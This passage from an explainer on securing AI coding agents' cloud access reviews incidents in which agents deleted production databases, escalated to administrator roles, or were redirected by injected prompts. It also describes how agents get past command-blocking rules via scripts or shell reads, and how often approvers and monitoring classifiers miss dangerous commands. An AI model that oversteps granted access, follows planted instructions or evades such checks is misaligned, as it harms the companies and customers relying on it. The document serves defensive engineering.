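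That seems right for a theft of this size, although the Amazon Q attacker had tried to turn users' own agents against them more than a year earlier. The tool's exact role is less certain, because Muncaster doesn't describe what it was or how it gave access to the other computers. The attackers may have used prompt injection, or simply given the tool orders as if they were B. If the tool could reach machines that B couldn't, it gave whoever controlled B's computer more access than B had. Security researchers call this a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

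Some coverage overstated AI's role. Constantin first writes that the attackers used the AI tool to take control of the wallets, but later reports, as Muncaster does, that they used it to reach two engineers' computers. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, attributes the theft to coding with AI. The engineer in June was trying to install an AI coding tool, but the infection came from the advertisement, and an engineer looking for any other tool could have clicked on it. Still, Binance has since rebuilt the AI tool and its access controls, so it evidently considered the tool's access part of the problem.

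### Credentials on developers' machines

At both Binance and PocketOS, a powerful token was stored on a computer where it could be found. A thief found the one at Binance and the company's own agent found the one at PocketOS, and both could use what they found because a token works for anyone who has it.

Such credentials tend to accumulate on developers' laptops. AWS's command-line tools, for example, keep theirs in the `~/.aws` folder, and a post on ramimac.me warns that agents and this folder "don't mix". An agent with a shell can usually read keys for projects unrelated to its task, so a mistake or an injected instruction in a harmless project can affect production.

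Long-lived keys make this worse because they work until someone revokes them, so a thief can copy one and use it months later from another computer. At Binance, nine days passed between the takeover of A's computer and the theft. Short-lived credentials reduce this risk, though an attacker who still controls the computer can often wait for the next one.

A company also has to know about a theft before it can revoke the key. Segal points out that an employee who ran malware during a job interview has a reason to keep quiet, since reporting it means admitting to looking for another job. Segal has no information that this happened at Binance. Segal recommends that companies promise in advance not to punish employees for such reports.

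### Actions that nobody can trace

Cloud providers log each action under the identity that the credential belongs to. If an agent shares an engineer's key and that key is used to delete a database, the log shows only the engineer's identity. The engineer may have typed the command, the agent may have made a mistake or followed a planted instruction, or a thief may have used a copy of the key. These possibilities call for different responses, from fixing a script to replacing every credential in the company.

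At Binance, the attackers used one engineer's credentials from another engineer's computer. A log that recorded only the credentials would have pointed to their owner, who wasn't involved in the deployment. The network address and time of a request can help identify who made it, but they can't distinguish an agent from its user when both work on the same laptop in the same hour.

Sharing an identity with an engineer also makes an agent hard to stop quickly. Revoking its key locks out the engineer and anything else that uses the key, possibly in the middle of an outage. Sharing also makes it hard to tell from a company's records whether an agent or a person made a mistake, which the company needs to know to compare the two.

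Giving each agent its own identity solves only part of this problem. The log would then show that the agent deleted the database, but not whether a planted instruction had caused it to. To find out, investigators need a record of what the agent read before it acted. Coding agents often keep such a record on the developer's computer, where an attacker who controls the machine can delete it.

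## How organisations restrict cloud access, and what the restrictions cost

Giving an agent its own identity helps a company find out what the agent did, but only limits on that identity can prevent damage. Each limit also removes part of the agent's feedback loop, which a person then has to supply.

### Six levels of access

| Access | Checks the agent can run | Damage still possible | What a person must do |
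|---|---|---|---|
| No credentials | Validation, and policy checks on the files | A bad configuration that somebody later applies | Run every plan and deployment, and report the results |
| Read-only | The same, plus queries about live resources and logs | Leaked secrets and customer data | Run the plan and make every change |
| Plan but not apply | Everything before deployment | The same leaks, plus harm from code that the plan runs | Deploy and test |
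| Free use of a sandbox account | All five checks, on a test copy | A large bill, and damage to anything connected to the sandbox | Move the finished change to production |
| Apply through a pipeline with an approval gate | All five, with a health check on production after approval | Whatever the approver misses | Approve each change |
| Limited action in production | Health checks on the live system after each permitted action | Misuse of the permitted actions | Set the limits, and take over when the agent fails |

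In the earlier database example, an agent without credentials would have found two of the five mistakes, and an agent that could plan but not apply would have found three.

A pipeline is a program, usually on a separate computer, that puts every change through the same steps. The agent proposes a change, and the pipeline holds the credential that can apply it. Allowing an agent to take only certain actions suits incident response, where customers are waiting. For example, a company might let an agent restart a service or roll back a release at any hour, but not delete anything or change permissions.

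The levels are ordered by how much the agent can change, which isn't always the order of risk. An agent that can read every customer's records may do more harm than one with full control of an empty sandbox. Teams can also combine levels, for example by giving an agent free use of a sandbox and read-only access to production.

### Limits on what a credential can do

Coding agents have their own settings for blocking commands, but an agent can get past many of these blocks. In *AI Coding Assistants and Infrastructure as Code*, Moustakis (2026) explains that if a rule stops Claude Code from running `terraform apply`, the agent could still write the command into a script and run the script. A rule that stops Claude Code's file-reading tool from opening a credentials file also doesn't stop the shell command `cat` from printing it. Moustakis recommends such rules but relies on limiting the permissions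 of the agent's credential, so that the agent can't delete resources even if it gets past the rules.

On AWS, a team could attach this statement to the agent's role:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": ["rds:DeleteDBInstance", "rds:ModifyDBInstance"],
  "Resource": "*"
}
```

An organisation can use an AWS policy to stop an agent from deleting a managed database or changing its settings, even if another policy allows these actions. One of those settings protects the database from deletion, so an agent that could change the settings could remove the protection. But blocking changes also stops the agent from giving a busy database more storage, so somebody else has to do that.

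Permission to create roles needs particular care, because an agent that has it may be able to give itself more access. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which an engineer asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing. Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account, and an automatic check stopped it.

Short-lived credentials limit how long an agent or a thief can use a key. HashiCorp describes an arrangement for its hosted Terraform service that works roughly like this:

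1. The agent proposes a change, and the service starts a run.
2. The service sends the cloud provider a signed token that identifies the project and workspace.
3. The provider checks the token against rules that the company has set, and returns temporary credentials for one role.
4. Terraform uses them for that run, and they stop working when it ends.

The agent never holds a cloud credential, and there is none on the engineer's laptop for it to find. Even a short-lived credential can be misused before it expires, though. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so no practical expiry time would have prevented it.

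HashiCorp also recommends giving each agent its own identity and each project its own cloud account, so that an agent working on one project has no permissions in another. This takes work to set up, and few companies seem to have done it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026), a survey sponsored by a company that sells identity software for programs, found that most agents had no distinct identity and inherited permissions from people or shared accounts.

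### Policy checks outside the agent's control

A policy check protects production only if the agent can't skip it or edit its rules. On HashiCorp's service, breaking a mandatory rule stops the run between the plan and the apply, while breaking an advisory rule only produces a warning. An agent can run the same rules earlier to find its mistakes, but the pipeline's check determines whether the changes can be applied.

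The rules also need constant upkeep. Encore's *What Happens When You Give an AI Agent Your AWS Credentials* (2026) describes a hypothetical security team that bans public databases of one type. A month later, the agent starts using another AWS database service, whose different settings the rule doesn't cover.

Encore sells a framework that limits what infrastructure an agent can request. In its code, the agent can request a database but cannot specify the database's network or firewall. The platform fills these in from settings that the infrastructure team chose. This prevents the agent from misconfiguring them, but a team with an unusual requirement may be unable to specify it.

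### Slower and reversible deletion

Deletion protection is a setting that makes the cloud provider refuse to delete a resource until somebody turns the setting off. Terraform has a similar option, `prevent_destroy`, which rejects any plan that would destroy the resource. Moustakis recommends using both. The Terraform option is weaker because it's a line in a file that the agent can edit, and it doesn't stop deletions made through the AWS command line.

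With delayed deletion, the provider accepts the request but keeps the data for a while. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended its 48-hour delay from the dashboard to the API, and Abdelwahab reports that it now also delays the deletion of a volume's backups. The agent gets the same response as before, so the delay doesn't slow it down. The company using the agent still pays for storage it no longer wants, and somebody has to notice a mistaken deletion within two days. PocketOS would have noticed in time because its customers lost their bookings at once, but a rarely used archive could be permanently deleted before anyone looked.

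Backups in a separate account can't be deleted with credentials that work only in the original account. They would have helped at DataTalks.Club, where AWS deleted the automatic backups along with the database. A company that backs up every night can still lose a day of records. It should also test that it can restore its backups before it needs them.

The database tool can also block some destructive changes. Madden describes changes in Prisma 8 that remove the command for wiping a database and require each schema change to specify which version it starts from. If the agent has connected to the wrong database, the versions probably won't match, and Prisma stops before changing anything. Madden acknowledges that no tool can stop an agent that has the database password and connects directly.

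Spending caps limit financial losses. An agent in a retry loop can create a server on every attempt without deleting it, and Cyera lists runaway spending on APIs among the harms that agents have caused. Willison's $5 budget worked because the experiment was small. Cloud billing data usually arrives hours late, so a limit on the number and size of servers an agent can create takes effect sooner than a limit on the bill.

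### Which safeguards would have stopped the known incidents

This table covers the incidents from the last two sections. The entries are judgments based on the published accounts:

| Case | What would probably have prevented or limited the harm | What would not have been enough |
|---|---|---|
| DataTalks.Club | A credential that could plan but not apply, or deletion protection on the database | Approval of each command, because Grigorev saw the proposal to destroy and let it run |
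| PocketOS | A token that worked only in staging, or delayed deletion | A narrow credential for the agent, while the broad token stayed on the same computer |
| AWS Cost Explorer | A narrower role, if Amazon's account is right | Backups alone, because the reported harm was a 13-hour interruption |
| Replit | A separate development database | An instruction to freeze changes |
| Lemos's database | Test settings without the live database's address | Deletion protection, which covers the database but not the rows in it |
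| Supabase website | A read-only credential for comparing schemas | A ban on applying changes, because the agent ran a comparison command |
| Amazon Q tampering | Narrow credentials on each user's computer | Instructions to the agent, which the planted prompt could contradict |
| Binance theft | A deployment token that couldn't reach the system that signed transactions | A second engineer's approval, if the attackers also controlled that engineer's computer |

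No single safeguard works in every row. Limits on what a credential can access come closest, but they depend on the company knowing about every credential the agent can find. Deletion protection and delayed deletion are easier to switch on, but they would not have helped Lemos, whose database survived with its tables empty. A company needs a backup to recover from that kind of loss.

### Gaps at the lower levels

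The risk of giving an agent read-only access depends largely on what it can read. AWS's ready-made read-only policy allows it to open files in storage buckets, where many teams keep their Terraform state. Fee (2026), in *Infrastructure as Code With AI Coding Agents*, warns that marking a password as sensitive hides it from Terraform's normal output but leaves it in the state file and in saved plans. An agent that finds a database password there could log in and change data, even though its cloud credential allows only reading.

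A plan can also run code. Terraform has a feature called an external data source, which fetches a value by running a program:

```hcl
data "external" "lookup" {
  program = ["bash", "lookup.sh"]
}
```

`terraform plan` runs `lookup.sh` in Terraform's own environment, which may include credentials. If those credentials allow deleting a database, the script can delete it before anyone runs `terraform apply`. Fee therefore advises treating a plan on untrusted files as running untrusted code. This matters most when a pipeline plans every proposed change automatically, because a stranger's pull request could then run a program with the pipeline's access. `terraform test` needs similar care because it can create real resources.

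Restricting the credential instead of the command closes most of this gap. A plan needs to read the state file and usually to lock it, so that nobody else changes it at the same time, but it doesn't need permission to change cloud resources.

A sandbox account is safe because it has no real data, little traffic and no connection to other teams' systems, but for the same reasons, tests there can miss problems that occur in production. For example, a schema change that takes a second on an empty table may lock a large one for an hour. According to Madden, Prisma plans a service that would copy the production database, try the change on the copy and report the result. This test would be much more realistic, but the copy would contain customers' records, so letting an agent read it would give up part of the sandbox's protection.

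### How people approve changes

An approval gate relies on a person noticing what is wrong. The approval should also cover the exact change that goes ahead, which takes two commands in Terraform:

```
terraform plan -out=change.tfplan
terraform apply change.tfplan
```

The first saves the plan to a file for a person to review, and the second carries out that file without asking again. Fee recommends tying the approval to the code version, the workspace and the file's digest, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file. Otherwise an agent could get approval for one plan and apply another. If an apply fails halfway, the result also won't match what the reviewer approved.

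The harder problem is that people stop reading permission requests, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Anthropic later reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of the individual actions they are asked about. Most of those actions are probably safe, so the figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue, and Anthropic also ran an experiment. A research company paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with Claude Code. Partway through each session, the research company replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

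The testers rejected 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Early in a session they rejected about 17%, and after 50 or more requests about 5%. Anthropic's automatic classifier, a model that reviews each action before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands:

| Outcome | Commands |
|---|---|
| Both the tester and the classifier blocked it | 137 |
| Only the classifier blocked it | 800 |
| Only the tester blocked it | 6 |
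| Neither blocked it | 110 |

Using the testers as well as the classifier would have stopped only six more commands than the classifier alone. The testers knew they were in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so engineers guarding a real database would probably do better. Anthropic also sells Claude Code and was explaining why it had made the classifier the default. But low stakes are unlikely to explain the decline over a session, because the stakes didn't change.

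Anthropic found a similar gap in real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode, and those doing riskier work may have preferred to approve each step.

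People may read more carefully when there is less to read. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work, compared with 3% of its individual actions. Many of those rejections are probably about taste or approach rather than danger, but they show that users look at the plans. One request to approve a short, finished change is therefore likely to get more attention than 50 requests along the way. A Terraform plan that lists hundreds of resources could still get very little attention. A pipeline can help by listing every deletion and replacement first.

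The classifier isn't enough by itself either. In a test, it missed 7% of the attacks that Apollo Research designed to get past it, even after improvements. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

### When autonomy pays for itself

To compare the time a restriction adds with the losses it prevents, suppose an agent needs twelve six-minute trial runs to get a configuration working. If the agent can start the runs itself, they take 72 minutes and nobody has to be present.

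Now suppose a person has to start each run. The agent waits 20 minutes on average for that person to become free, and the person spends five minutes starting the run and reporting the result. Each run then takes 31 minutes. The twelve runs together take 372 minutes and use an hour of the person's time.

If that hour is worth $100, letting the agent work alone saves $100 per task. Suppose its access also lets it destroy a database, at a cost of $500,000. Autonomy breaks even when

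```
extra chance of a loss per task × cost of the loss = $100
```

which is one such loss in 5,000 tasks. If the company can recover the database from a backup, so that a deletion costs only $5,000, autonomy breaks even at one loss in 50 tasks. A good backup lets the company tolerate a hundred times as many deletions for the same benefit.

Few companies have to choose between these two extremes. The agent could do its twelve trial runs in a sandbox and then ask a person to approve a single deployment to production:

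| Arrangement | Total time | Person's time |
|---|---|---|
| Agent starts every run | 72 minutes | None |
| Person starts every run | 372 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Twelve runs in a sandbox, then one approved deployment | 103 minutes | 5 minutes |
| The same, with 30 minutes of careful review | 128 minutes | 30 minutes |

The third arrangement keeps about 90% of the time saving, provided the sandbox reproduces the problems that matter. The final approval takes five minutes of the person's time, which costs about $8, so it is worthwhile if it prevents one $500,000 loss in 60,000 tasks. Even a half-hour review is worthwhile if it prevents one such loss in 10,000 tasks.

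The comparison leaves out a lot:

- It puts no price on delay. If each hour of waiting cost the project another $100, autonomy would be worth $600 per task, and it would break even at one $500,000 loss in about 830 tasks.
- It assumes that the person catches every mistake. Someone who caught only 13.6% of them, like Anthropic's testers, would justify the hour only if the agent would otherwise cause a $500,000 loss at least once in 680 tasks.
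- It treats one loss of $500,000 as equal to a hundred of $5,000, although the first could bankrupt a small company.
- It ignores customers, who may lose more than the company does and who had no say in the decision.
- It ignores the charges for the model and the cloud, and the cost of building the sandbox.

The extra chance of a loss is also the number companies know least about. OpenAI's rate of one flagged action in about 1,600 coding tasks can't be used in its place, because it covers much more than deletions and doesn't reflect what a particular agent's credentials allow.

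### What Amazon and other companies do

Amazon has described two sets of restrictions since its coding agents became controversial, and disputes much of the reporting on the second. After the Cost Explorer outage of December 2025, it introduced what it calls "mandatory peer review for production access". It hasn't said whether a colleague must review every change or only the granting of access.

Quinn (2026) objects in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* that peer review needs the people Amazon has been laying off. The company cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. The layoffs don't prove that reviewers are short of time, since many of the October cuts were of middle managers. But the objection applies to any company that expects agents to write more changes while fewer people check them.

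After the March 2026 outages of Amazon's shopping website, the Financial Times reported on an internal email from senior vice president Dave Treadwell about the company's response. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon denied this to Fortune. In its own statement, Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools.

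Other reports describe broader restrictions. In a note obtained by CNBC, Treadwell wrote that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shop (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*, drawing on other coverage of the internal documents, reports that for 90 days engineers working on about 335 critical systems would have to get extra approvals, document their changes and go through stricter automatic checks.

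These accounts are mostly compatible. If the extra approvals covered every change to a critical system, whether a person or an AI wrote it, Amazon could truthfully deny having a rule aimed at AI. Either way, Amazon had a clear reason to be cautious, since it reportedly lost 6.3 million orders in one of the outages.

Amazon links only one of the March incidents to an AI tool, and says an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. If so, restricting the tool's credentials wouldn't have helped, because the engineer had the access. The safeguard that should have limited the damage from an engineer's mistake failed, as Amazon more or less concedes.

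Surveys suggest that most companies also require approval, at least officially. In Pulumi's survey, 62% of respondents let agents change production with approval and 19% let them do so without it. Another 9% restricted agents to other environments, and 10% didn't let them change infrastructure at all. Of those who described how their AI monitoring works, 37% had it suggest fixes, 31% let it make repairs with approval and 12% let it act alone. Respondents trusted agents more than these rules suggest, since 63% said they trusted them to change production.

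Teleport (2026), which sells identity and access software, paints a less cautious picture. It commissioned interviews with 205 security and infrastructure leaders in December 2025:

| Finding | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| AI systems have more access than a person in the same role | 70% |
| AI systems rely on static credentials, which don't expire by themselves | 67% |
| AI changes infrastructure without human oversight at least monthly | 43% |

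The last figure is more than twice Pulumi's 19%, partly because the surveys covered different things. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates* reports that Teleport counted agents, compliance automation and communication between machines as AI in infrastructure.

Teleport's main finding is that 76% of organisations that gave AI too much access had experienced or suspected an AI-related security incident, compared with 17% of those that gave it only what it needed. These figures can't show that cutting access would reduce incidents by the same factor, because a company that has had an incident is more likely to decide that its AI had too much access, and companies that limit access probably differ in other ways too.

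### Whether approval removes the gain

Encore argues that keeping agents away from infrastructure brings back the delay that coding agents were meant to remove. An agent writes a feature in minutes, and then the feature waits for somebody to write the Terraform, review it and create the database. If the agent writes the Terraform too, the work waits for a reviewer instead, as in ordinary programming. HashiCorp, which sells approval and policy tools, agrees.

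Some evidence suggests that fewer interruptions raise output. At companies that adopted Anthropic's automatic mode, its users merged or proposed about 25% more pull requests, although keener users may have adopted it first. Gusto, a payroll company, told Anthropic that constant permission requests had been pushing its engineers to switch off the checks altogether. A strict rule can therefore leave a company with less protection than a looser one. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks off.

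A company can accept this argument against requiring approval for every action and still keep the approvals that matter. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a tool that an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro built before Claude Code had an automatic mode. The tool sent each action to a small model, approved about 90% of actions as routine and passed the sensitive ones to a person. If one run in ten needed a person in the earlier example, the twelve runs would take about 102 minutes on average instead of 372. The saving depends on the model sorting the actions correctly, and a deletion that it misclassified as routine would run without a person's approval.

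The other way to reduce the drawbacks of restricting access is to widen it as an agent builds up a track record. Fee suggests starting with documentation and a module outside production, then adding read-only access to runs, and finally adding permission to make changes, one tool and one task at a time. HashiCorp argues for a similar approach, provided that separate accounts already limit what the agent could damage.

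The larger the possible loss, the longer the clean record a company needs before it can rely on an agent. To be 95% confident that an agent causes a loss in fewer than one task in 50, the company needs to see about 150 similar tasks without a loss. For one in 5,000, it needs about 15,000. These rates are the two break-even points in the example, so a clean record can fairly soon justify letting an agent make changes that the company can reverse. At 100 tasks a day, an agent would reach 150 on the second day but would need about seven months of working days to reach 15,000. By then, the company would probably have replaced the model that produced the record.
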